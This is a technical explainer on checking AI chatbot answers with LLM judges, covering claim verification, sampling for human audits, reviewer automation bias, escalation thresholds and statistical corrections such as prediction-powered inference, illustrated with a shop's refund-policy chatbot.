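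Splitting sentences into smaller claims may add little. In *MiniCheck*, splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and lowered the small model's by 1.4, while multiplying the cost by two to four. But some compound claims need splitting. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives a scientific example with two supported parts and one contradicted part. The checker passed the claim as a whole and found the contradiction only when it checked the parts separately. A sensible default is to check one sentence at a time and split those that make several assertions.

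The style of even a short claim can influence whether a checker judges it supported. Godbole and Jia measured how many two-word sequences each claim shared with its source. In summaries and long answers to questions, checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the source's wording. They were also more likely to reject supported claims that heavily paraphrased the source.

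This bias favours familiar wording rather than fluent prose, but it can let the same mistake through. "Refunds close 30 days after delivery" differs from the shop's policy by one number, and the resemblance could make the error easier to miss. A correct answer in friendlier language could fail because it sounds less like the policy. Splitting an answer into claims removes the influence of the surrounding prose, but the judge can still be biased when it compares each claim with the source.

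The splitter can introduce its own errors. If it turns "I believe the deadline is 2 April" into "The deadline is 2 April", it removes the chatbot's hedge before the claim reaches the judge.

A team can test the support decision by rewriting claims while keeping the evidence fixed. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) does this for claims about images, with rewrites that correct grammar or improve fluency. It also points out that some wording changes should affect the verdict. Evidence that sales rose "considerably" may not support a claim that they rose "dramatically". The shop should therefore have a person confirm that each rewrite keeps the original meaning.

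### What the check misses

Even a judge that labels every claim correctly can pass a bad answer, because it checks only what the answer contains. If the policy excludes headphones with broken seals and the chatbot doesn't mention this, every claim in its answer may be supported, but the customer may still make a wasted trip. To find omissions, the judge needs a list of what the answer should contain, such as a rubric written for that question.

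True claims can also mislead in combination. Suppose the chatbot tells the customer on 20 March, "You can print a return label at any time. Refunds reach your card within five days." Both sentences may match the policy, but together they suggest that the customer can still get a refund, which a judge will miss if it checks each sentence separately.

The chatbot can also draw a wrong conclusion from correct facts. It may give the right delivery date and 14-day period but miscalculate the deadline as 18 March. The judge will catch this error only if it treats the deadline as a claim and does the calculation itself. Splitting the answer into facts that appear in the source can leave out the deadline, which has to be inferred from them.

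Checking an answer against its source doesn't catch errors in the source itself. It can also miss failed retrieval, where the search returns the wrong document, such as the 30-day policy for business customers, and the chatbot follows it faithfully. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, groundedness and the quality of the search results were essentially unrelated across system designs, with a correlation of −0.01, and about 5% of the designs combined high groundedness with poor retrieval. The shop needs to check separately whether the search found the right policy, and should show the judge the current policy as well as what the chatbot retrieved.

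A chatbot can also pass by being vague. "Refunds are available for a limited time after delivery" is fully grounded but useless to the customer. FACTS Grounding has a separate check for answers that don't properly address the request, such as one that attributes a fall in revenue to unspecified "challenges". In the first version, this check lowered scores by only 1% to 5%, partly because all three judges had to reject an answer to disqualify it. The judges' published error rates suggest that each missed 63% to 81% of the inadequate answers in a separate test, so the check is a weak safeguard against vagueness.

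### Checks that don't need a judge

Ordinary code can do some of this work more reliably than a language model. A script can search the source for any words the chatbot puts in quotation marks. It can also search for the passages a judge model quotes as evidence, which catches invented quotations. The script should ignore differences in spacing and punctuation. A person or a judge model still has to decide whether a genuine quotation supports the claim.

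Code can also compare the numbers in a claim with those in the source, as one rule in Hobbs and Hinson's system does. That rule and one other decided only 189 of the 29,320 test claims, so such rules supplement a judge rather than replace it. Simple matching can also mislead, because "30 days" may match text elsewhere in the policy, and the correct deadline of 17 March would find no match because the policy doesn't contain that date.

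A script can confirm that a link works and belongs to an approved site, but these checks don't show whether the page supports the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also notes that an answer can contain a link that doesn't support its main claim.

The best exact check for the headphones is to calculate the refund deadline. A script can add the 14-day refund period in the shop's settings to the delivery date in its order system, extract the date from the chatbot's answer, and fail the answer if the two dates differ. The script will reject 2 April however well the chatbot explains it, as long as the script extracts the right date and the shop keeps its settings up to date.

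## Choosing which outputs people review

A script can check the refund deadline in every answer a support chatbot gives, but most of what the chatbot writes has no exact test. LLM judges grade the rest, and only a person reading the answer will catch some of their mistakes. In a human audit, people review a sample of outputs that the judge has already graded. What reviewers can learn depends on how the team chooses the sample.

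### Three aims that need different samples

To find failures that the judge misses, the shop should have people review the outputs most likely to contain them, such as answers about a policy that changed last week or conversations that ended in a complaint. Ten such failures are useful even if nobody knows how common they are, because engineers can fix their causes.

To measure how often the judge is wrong, the shop needs a representative sample of all its answers. Reviewing only answers that drew complaints would make the judge look far worse than it is. Methods that correct a judge's scores also need a representative sample. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to estimate a judge's error rates, and assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample.

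Judge drift is a change in the judge's scores when the quality of the outputs hasn't changed. To detect it, the shop should have the judge regrade a fixed set of labelled answers every week, and whenever someone changes the judge's model or prompt. Suppose the judge's pass rate on live traffic rises from 84% to 90%. If it rises by as much on the fixed set, the judge has probably changed. If it stays the same there, the live questions or answers have changed, though not necessarily for the better. The new chatbot may just be more polished, which a fixed set of old, terse answers can't reveal, so the shop also needs fresh labels from current traffic.

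### Ways to draw the sample

| Design | How it works | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Every answer has the same chance of selection | Measuring overall error rates | Finds few examples of rare failures |
| Stratified | The team divides answers by topic or score and samples each group at random | Measuring errors in small but important groups | Overall figures need reweighting |
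| Weighted toward doubt | Answers have a higher chance if judges disagree or have low confidence | Finding failures with few reviews | Finds few errors that judges make confidently and together |
| Flagged only | People review only the answers that the judge failed | Correcting false alarms | Finds none of the bad answers that the judge passed |

*ACT as Human* (2025) describes a version of the third design, in which a second model estimates which machine labels are wrong and people use those estimates to choose a fixed number of labels to correct. This is a sensible way to correct as many labels as possible, but it depends on the second model detecting the errors. Searching for disagreement would have skipped every case in which all nine of Kohli's judges agreed on a wrong answer.

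### What flagged answers can't show

In the 400-answer audit described earlier, the judge passed 336 answers, and the specialist failed 52 of them, or 15.5%. If the judge then passes 8,200 of 10,000 answers and the same share of those is bad, it will have passed about 1,270 bad answers.

A team that reviews only the 1,800 failed answers will see none of the bad answers that the judge passed. At the audit's rates, the team will find that about 1,460 of the failed answers are bad and 340 are good, so the judge is right about 81% of the time when it fails an answer. The team can't tell from these reviews how many bad answers the judge missed, because the results would be the same if it had missed none.

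Tuning the judge on these reviews could make it pass even more fluent wrong answers. Every mistake among the failed answers is a good answer that the judge rejected, so engineers who correct only those mistakes will push the judge to pass more answers.

### Reweighting an uneven sample

Suppose the shop instead draws 200 answers at random from those the judge passed and 200 from those it failed. The specialist finds 31 bad answers in the first group and 162 in the second. The combined rate of 193 in 400, or 48%, is much too high for the chatbot as a whole, because answers the judge failed make up half of the sample but only 18% of the traffic.

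To correct for this, the shop gives each reviewed answer a weight:

weight = answers in the group / answers reviewed in the group

| Judge's verdict | Answers | Reviewed | Weight | Bad answers found | Estimated bad answers in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 8,200 | 200 | 41 | 31 | 1,271 |
| Fail | 1,800 | 200 | 9 | 162 | 1,458 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | | 193 | 2,729 |

The estimated share of bad answers is 27%. The weights matter even more for specificity, the share of bad answers that the judge marks as bad. The judge seems to catch 84% of bad answers (162 of 193) without the weights, but it catches 53% (1,458 of 2,729) with them.

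Most of the uncertainty in the 53% estimate comes from the passed answers, because each bad answer found among them counts as 41. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 200 reviews in each group. Reviewing 300 passed and 100 failed answers would reduce it to about 7.

The same method works when each answer has its own chance of selection, as in a sample that favors answers whose quality is in doubt. Each answer's weight is 1 divided by its chance of selection, so the team must record that chance when it draws the sample. Weighting can't correct for answers that had no chance of selection. Very small chances are also a problem, because a single bad answer with a 1 in 500 chance of selection counts as 500 bad answers and can swing the estimate.

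### How many reviews are enough

If a failure affects a share p of all answers, the chance that n random reviews contain no example of it is

(1 − p)^n

If a failure affects 1% of answers, the chance that none of the reviewed answers has it is 0.99^100, or 37%, with 100 reviews and about 5% with 300. The table compares these chances with the margin of error for a pass rate, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the pass rate. The shop's true pass rate was 74% in the audit, and the margin is widest at 50%.

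| Random reviews | Chance of missing a 1% failure entirely | Margin for a 74% pass rate | Margin for a 50% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | ±8.6 points | ±9.8 points |
| 300 | 5% | ±5.0 points | ±5.7 points |
| 400 | 2% | ±4.3 points | ±4.9 points |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | ±2.7 points | ±3.1 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many reviews. The amount of traffic hardly affects the margin, so 400 reviews give about as precise an estimate for a million answers as for 10,000.

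Stratifying can make a rare failure much easier to find. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong, and all of them concern customs charges, which make up 5% of questions. Then one in five customs answers is wrong, and a random sample of 20 customs answers has only about a 1% chance of missing the problem. A simple random sample of all answers would need more than 400 reviews to make a miss that unlikely. But the shop must already suspect customs answers or routinely sample every topic.

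These margins account only for random sampling error. If reviewers overlook errors in polished answers, 1,000 reviews will give a precise but biased estimate.

### Using other models to choose the sample

Expert labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for samples that tell them more than random ones. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, estimate how strongly a judge's scores correlate with people's, using only 5 to 50 labels. Their method has four steps:

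1. The judge and several other models score every output.
2. A program draws 20 random samples of the size that people can afford to label.
3. It keeps the sample in which the judge's correlation with the other models is closest to its correlation with them over all the outputs.
4. People label that sample, and the team calculates the judge's correlation with them.

Across 15 sets of human ratings and five judges, the method's average error was 18.7% lower than with random samples. It needed 32.5% fewer labels on average to reach the same accuracy. In one medical example, where experts cost $500 an hour and each label took five minutes, it saved about $1,042.

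A team that runs only one audit has less to gain, because the chosen sample gave a better estimate than a random one in only 53.8% of single trials, and with 50 labels the two were about even. The lower average error presumably comes from avoiding the occasional very bad sample. Unell and colleagues also report that their method beat stratified sampling, but the stratified version they tested took equal numbers from each range of scores and didn't reweight them, so this isn't evidence against the stratified design above.

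The method has a more basic limit for fluency bias. It works if a sample that represents how models agree with each other also represents how the judge agrees with people. If all the models give high scores to the same polished mistakes, their scores can't help select a sample that exposes those mistakes.

Other active methods, such as those in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) and *Which LLM to pick?* (2026), choose queries for people to label so that a team can identify the best of several language models. Queries that separate two chatbots well may not be representative of the judge's errors, so the team shouldn't reuse those labels to measure its judge unless it knows each query's chance of selection.

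### Hiding the judge's verdict

Reviewers who can see the judge's verdict tend to agree with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of automation bias, or excessive reliance on automated output, in aviation, medical diagnosis and other settings. People follow wrong advice and overlook problems that the system doesn't flag.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how seeing a model's suggestions affects people's labels. In their preregistered experiment, 410 crowdworkers tagged quotes from community conversations with themes, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Five people labelled each quote, and a majority decided each tag. In the main test, people who worked without suggestions chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had chosen, while groups that saw GPT-4's tags as suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them. The suggestions didn't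 save time, but people in most of the groups that saw them felt more confident in their answers.

The researchers then used both sets of human labels to grade GPT-4. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions in text form, although GPT-4's tags were the same in both comparisons. A majority vote didn't prevent this, because all five people had seen the same suggestions. A shop that shows reviewers the judge's verdict could inflate the measured agreement between them in the same way. The study's task was subjective and the workers weren't specialists, so the effect may be smaller for an expert checking a refund deadline.

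A less controlled comparison suggests the same effect. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, people matched GPT-4o's labels 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% when they saw its labels first. The two conditions used different topics, which could explain part of the gap. Some of the extra agreement may also have been justified, since GPT-4o was often right when it disagreed with people.

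The simplest protection is for reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the judge's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI. The team can then reveal the judge's verdict and let the reviewer reconsider, because the judge may have found a real error. The team should store both of the reviewer's verdicts but count only the first as independent evidence of agreement.

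The review form can also discourage people from reporting errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon emission figures, all presented as an AI's suggestions, against tables in company reports. Some of the figures were wrong. Participants who had to type a correction for each figure they rejected ended up rejecting fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so overall accuracy barely changed (68%, compared with 66%). A team that mainly wants to find missed errors should still make a fail as easy to record as a pass, or ask for a reason in both cases.

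Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. People who had expressed distrust of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more of the errors. Because everyone saw a suggestion, the experiment doesn't measure how much the suggestions influenced people.

### Do explanations help reviewers?

A judge's written feedback may help reviewers, but it is also fluent text that argues for one side. Research on explanations mostly concerns AI answers rather than judges' verdicts, and the results are mixed.

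*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions. People relied more on an AI's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. Links to sources made them rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. Explanations that contradicted themselves also reduced reliance on wrong answers, so some people were evidently reading closely.

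*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment in which high-school graduates judged AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems that they mostly couldn't solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants accepted about 54% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58% with an argument in favour, and 47% with arguments both for and against. Each condition had only 25 people and about 100 wrong answers, so the rise from 54% to 58% could easily be chance. The seven-point drop with two-sided arguments is more promising, but it isn't firm evidence either with samples this small.

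*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also found that arguments for both possible answers helped people when the AI was wrong, but found no overall advantage. In the paper's second study, people became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Letting reviewers search the web is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. The shop should put the relevant policy clause and the delivery date next to the answer, so the reviewer doesn't have to decide what to look for.

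Explanations can help when readers have everything they need to check the reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on law-school admission questions, which contain the facts needed to answer them. People were 72.5% accurate when they saw an AI's prediction and explanation, and 48.5% accurate when they saw only the prediction. The AI alone was 60% accurate. Even with the explanation, people corrected only 47.5% of the AI's wrong predictions.

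### Experts, second labels and disputes

A reviewer who can't see the judge's verdict can still pass the 30-day refund answer because it reads well, as crowdworkers did with assertive texts in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. The main defence is knowledge of the subject. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules, even though the rules were on the screen. Supplying a source therefore isn't always enough for a reviewer who doesn't know how to apply it.

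A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed. If each overlooks 30% of bad answers and their errors are independent, both will overlook only 9%. When they disagree, a third person can decide without knowing who gave which verdict. But if the same confident prose misleads both reviewers, they will agree, and the third person won't see the answer. The team can test for this by including some polished answers with known errors and counting how many its reviewers pass.

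Second labels also show how much the result depends on the choice of reviewer. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports a check of 60 outputs from an LLM application, in which the judge's kappa was 0.44 with one person and 0.15 with another. The two people agreed on 83% of cases, but their kappa was only 0.36. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used three expert annotators for each of its 1,994 items, but a team with a limited budget could have two people label a random fifth of its sample and use the remaining reviews for new answers.

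How to settle a dispute between reviewers depends on its cause. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lapses of attention from real differences in how people interpret the task. If one reviewer overlooked the 14-day rule, the third person can correct the label. If the two reviewers read a criterion differently, the shop should clarify it, because a majority vote would produce a label without resolving the question.

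### Sending uncertain cases to people

An audit checks verdicts the judge has already given. An escalation rule determines which verdicts to accept, usually by sending a case to a stronger judge or a person when the judge's confidence is low.

Measuring a judge's confidence is difficult. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found that judges overestimate how often people will agree with them, whether the researchers asked the judge for its confidence or used the probability it assigned to its verdict. On one set of chatbot answers, GPT-4 Turbo's confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average.

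Their alternative is to simulate several annotators. The judge compares the same two answers up to five times, each time after seeing a different set of examples of human preferences. The judge's confidence is the average of the resulting probabilities, and it is low when the simulated annotators disagree. This method cut GPT-4 Turbo's average gap to about 10 points.

The team then needs a threshold above which it will accept the judge's verdict. Jung and colleagues used 500 pairs with human labels. Starting from a very high threshold, they lowered it step by step, calculating at each step a cautious upper limit on how often the accepted verdicts would disagree with people. They stopped before the limit exceeded the disagreement they were willing to tolerate, α. The resulting guarantee is

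P(judge agrees with people, given confidence above the threshold) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee can fail if the 500 pairs happen to be unrepresentative. The researchers set the chance of this at no more than 10%.

To save money, they put three judges in a sequence. Mistral 7B went first, passed uncertain pairs to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that model passed what it was unsure of to GPT-4 Turbo. If GPT-4 Turbo was also unsure, the system gave no verdict. Coverage is the share of pairs that received one:

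| Test | Target agreement with people | Coverage | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of online posts (TL;DR) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers (Chatbot Arena) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo never met either target when it had to judge every pair. Meeting the targets left 44% of the summary pairs and 37% of the chatbot pairs without a verdict. If a team sent these to people, they would have to review about 4,430 of every 10,000 summary pairs. Accepting 80% agreement on the chatbot pairs raised coverage to 79.1%. All three judges are now old, and stronger ones might cover more.

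The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested one violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The method still met its targets more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. That is reassuring for a shop that changes its chatbot's model, but the shop would need fresh labels for a new refund policy or a new kind of question, because those are different kinds of change.

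### Confident mistakes

An escalation rule catches only the errors on which the judge's confidence is low. Suppose the judge evaluates the polished answer that promises refunds for 30 days, without the policy in its prompt. Every simulated annotator rates the answer clear and helpful, so confidence is high and no person reviews it. In Jung and colleagues' tests, people also tended to disagree about the pairs left without a verdict. The method is therefore good at finding matters of taste, but it may miss a polished factual error because annotators agree on the answer.

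Calibrating on customers' preferences can also hide the problem, because customers may like the same wrong answers as the judge. Labels from specialists would expose it. But if the judge is most confident when it wrongly favors a polished answer, raising the confidence threshold will remove the correct verdicts first. The procedure might then find no threshold that meets the target, and a person would have to review every case.

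Even with good labels, the guarantee applies only to average agreement across all accepted verdicts. With a 90% target and 55.7% coverage, judges would decide 5,570 of 10,000 cases and could disagree with people on 557 of them. If 500 of the accepted cases concerned refund deadlines, the judges could get every one wrong without breaking the guarantee. The shop could set a separate threshold for each important topic, but it would need enough labels for each one.

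The evaluation pipeline should also send a random sample of the judge's confident verdicts to specialists, who check them against the policy. If 1% of those verdicts are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error, however high the judge's confidence.

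## Correcting automated scores with human labels

An audit can also correct the average score of answers that nobody reviews. Suppose the shop's judge grades another 10,000 answers and passes 82% of them. In the 400-answer audit described earlier, the judge passed 84% and the support specialist only 74%, so the 82% is probably too high. The shop can use that 10-point gap as a rough estimate of how much to subtract.

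The correction applies to averages, such as the share of answers that are good, and doesn't change individual verdicts. If the judge passed the polished answer that promises refunds for 30 days, that answer remains a pass, and engineers still don't know which of the 8,200 passed answers are wrong.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the judge's average error on the answers that people labelled, and subtracts it from the judge's average on all the others:

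corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on the 10,000 − (judge's pass rate in the audit − specialist's pass rate in the audit)

For the shop, this gives 82% − (84% − 74%), or 72%.

The margin of error depends on the size of both samples:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N + v/n)

Here p is the judge's pass rate on the N = 10,000 answers, n = 400 is the number of human labels, and v is the variance of the judge's error. That error is +1 for each of the 52 bad answers the judge passed, −1 for each of the 12 good answers it failed, and 0 for the rest. So v is 64/400 − 0.10² = 0.15, and the margin is about 3.9 percentage points. Nearly all of the margin comes from having only 400 labels, so grading a million answers instead of 10,000 would only reduce it to 3.8.

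The specialist's labels alone give 74%, with a margin of 4.3 points. Without the judge, the shop would need about 490 labels to reduce the margin to 3.9 points, so the 10,000 verdicts save the specialist only about 90 labels. At the prices Soumik reported, the verdicts would cost between $10 and $150, which may still be a bargain if the specialist's time is expensive.

### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

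The Rogan-Gladen estimator dates from 1978, when epidemiologists used it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It starts from the two ways an answer can pass. If θ is the true share of good answers, then

judge's pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The audit put sensitivity at 96% and specificity at 50%, so θ is (0.82 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.50 − 1), or about 70%. The denominator, 0.46, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often.

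The two corrections disagree because the judge's pass rate is two points lower on the 10,000 answers than in the audit. PPI subtracts those two points from the specialist's 74%. Rogan-Gladen subtracts more than four because, with a J of 0.46, a one-point fall in the true pass rate lowers the judge's pass rate by only 0.46 points.

That inference is right if the chatbot really got worse. But a random sample of 400 can easily differ from the full traffic by two points by chance, and Rogan-Gladen magnifies that difference too. Its margin of error here is about 7 points, so the shop would do better to use the specialist's labels alone.

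### Which correction is more precise

A third method works better than both in this case. In the audit, 84.5% of the answers the judge passed (284 of 336) and 18.8% of those it failed (12 of 64) were good. If the same shares hold for the 10,000 answers, the true pass rate is 0.82 × 84.5% + 0.18 × 18.8%, or 72.7%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that for pass/fail verdicts this is equivalent, in large samples, to PPI++, a tuned version of PPI, and that no standard kind of estimator is more precise. PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they track the human labels poorly. They also proved that even plain PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. Both proofs assume that the labelled answers are a random sample of the same traffic.

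| Method | Estimated pass rate | Margin of error | Labels that would give the same margin without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 82% | ±0.8 points | |
| Specialist's 400 labels alone | 74% | ±4.3 points | 400 |
| PPI | 72% | ±3.9 points | about 490 |
| Tuned PPI | 72.7% | ±3.6 points | about 560 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 70% | ±7 points | about 150 |

The uncorrected figure is probably the furthest from the truth. Its margin of error is by far the smallest because that margin doesn't include the judge's bias.

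Chen and colleagues checked the theory with simulations of 2,000 answers, with human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of them. The tuned method's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI's. When the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of only 60%, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the tuned method's.

The researchers then used real votes from Chatbot Arena that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per comparison. They kept a random tenth of the votes as labels, had GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. In three of the six combinations of judge and rival model, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true win rate. The tuned method's intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide. Plain PPI's intervals were 35 to 44 points wide. Rogan-Gladen's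 were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them nearly useless for a quantity between 0 and 100.

The correction removed the judges' bias, but the judges seem to have added no precision to the human votes. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 votes alone would have given intervals only 23 to 26 points wide. Both judges were weak at this task, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46.

If the judge scores answers from 1 to 5, a team can apply the same idea by averaging the human scores for the answers at each judge score. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, this was more precise than assuming that human scores rise in a straight line with the judge's.

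### Why a judge saves so few labels

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. With an unlimited number of verdicts, the tuned method multiplies the effective number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the shop's audit, ρ is 0.55 and ρ² is 0.30, so the factor is 1.43. Even with unlimited automated verdicts, 400 human labels would give only about as much precision as 570 human labels alone.

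Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, used this formula to show how little a judge can help when the model under evaluation is as good as the judge. Their argument has four premises:

1. Both the true labels and the judge's verdicts are pass or fail.
2. The human labels come from a random sample, and the method uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the answers.
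3. The estimate must be unbiased.
4. The judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

The fourth premise is that a new model is at least as capable as its judge on a task where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Dorner and colleagues proved from the first three premises that no method can beat the factor above. They proved from the fourth that ρ² is at most 0.5. The factor is therefore at most 2, so a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

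To illustrate the second step, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Under the fourth premise, the judge must make at least 100 mistakes. A judge that makes exactly 100 is most useful if it fails every wrong answer and 100 right ones. Even then, only half of the answers it fails are wrong, ρ² is 0.44, and the factor is 1.8.

A judge with a high agreement rate doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. If 90% of answers are good and a judge passes a random 90% without reading them, it agrees with the true labels 82% of the time and its pass rate is exactly right. But its verdicts carry no information about quality, so ρ is 0 and the shop needs as many labels as it would without the judge.

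Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor for real models on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. It stayed below 2, and often far below on MMLU, except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. The models are from 2023 and 2024, but newer models don't weaken the proof because it concerns the judge's ability relative to that of the model being judged.

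A team can exceed the limit of 2 if the fourth premise doesn't hold. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the maximum factor rises to 4. The actual factor can be lower. The shop's judge makes 64 mistakes and the chatbot makes 104, so the maximum is 3.25, but the actual factor is 1.43.

Reference answers can help more, because they make judging easier than answering. In Han and colleagues' test on solar cells, Claude Opus 5.5 had a kappa of 0.56 without references and 0.98 with them, which implies factors of about 1.5 and 25. A reference also stays useful when the chatbot changes, unlike a label on an old answer.

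### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how often the judge errs. If the shop knew its judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, a formula in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) would reduce the margin from 4.3 points to about 1.5.

Their method tries to capture part of that benefit. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a plausible range calculated from the human labels. This prevents a small, unrepresentative sample from producing an absurd estimate of the judge's error rates. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with tuned PPI and similar methods. A version that also grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%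 compared with the best alternative, mostly when labels were scarce.

The limits introduce some bias. If a limit is wrong and stays fixed, the bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The method reduces this problem by narrowing the range only as labels accumulate, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers fixed values rather than the ranges they used in practice.

Feng and colleagues use the judge's error rates to test a claim instead of estimating an average. Suppose the shop wants to state that fewer than 30% of its answers are bad. If exactly 30% were bad, the judge would fail 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 4% of answers, or about 17.8%. After allowing for uncertainty in the error rates, the judge would have to fail fewer than about 15% of the 10,000 answers to support the claim, but it failed 18%. The specialist marked 26% of 400 answers as bad, so using this weak judge keeps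 the shop from making a claim that the specialist's labels alone would just support. Feng and colleagues accept that PPI is often better at detecting that a system is good enough, but they prefer their test because it also shows what kind of errors the judge makes.

### One correction for two products

Error rates measured once on a large set can be reused for a new product only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on that product. Fluency bias is one reason it might not.

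Suppose the audit covered the shop's old, terse chatbot. The new chatbot gives good answers 70% of the time, compared with 74% for the old one, but its bad answers are more fluent. The judge passes 96% of good answers from both chatbots, but catches only 30% of the new one's bad answers, compared with 50% of the old one's.

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 74% | 70% | Old, by 4 points |
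| Judge's pass rate | 84% | 88% | New, by 4 points |
| PPI, using the old chatbot's audit for both | 74% | 78% | New, by 4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, using the old chatbot's audit for both | 74% | 83% | New, by 9 points |
| Either method, with a separate audit for each | 74% | 70% | Old, by 4 points |

Subtracting the same ten points from both chatbots' pass rates doesn't change the judge's ranking. Applying the same Rogan-Gladen correction to both makes the error larger, because it divides the gap between the pass rates by J, which is less than 1. The shop would conclude that the new chatbot is nine points better when it is four points worse, and collecting more verdicts from the judge would make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

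Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions, and a judge read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. The shared correction used human labels only from Qwen, like a company that has labels for its current product but none for the challenger. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge:

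| Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 points | +4.8 points |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen's labels for both | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Tuned PPI, with separate labels for each | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. With the shared correction, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind Qwen (95% interval 19 to 49), when it was actually 5 points ahead. Fiedler didn't investigate why the judge treated the models differently, so this isn't evidence of fluency bias, but any consistent difference in how a judge treats models distorts the comparison in the same way.

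Using separate labels for biology identified the right winner but exaggerated the gap, and the true value fell below the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points. Tuned PPI relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is poor, so the labelled questions presumably showed a larger gap by chance.

Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each product, with its margin of error, before sharing a correction between them. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, a clear warning against sharing. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still gave Gemma a deficit that looked statistically significant. The check can therefore rule out sharing but can't show that sharing is safe. It also requires labels for both products, so sharing avoids less of the labeling work.

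Uncorrected scores sometimes get a comparison right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large judged Gemma right 72% of the time and Qwen 70%, though the true figures were 33% and 31%. Both scores were about 39 points too high, so the errors cancelled in the comparison. Errors may not cancel, even when a judge has a high agreement rate. Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge with 84% agreement could overstate one product's pass rate by 16 points and understate another's by 16. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right winner only if the products' true pass rates differ by more than 32 points.

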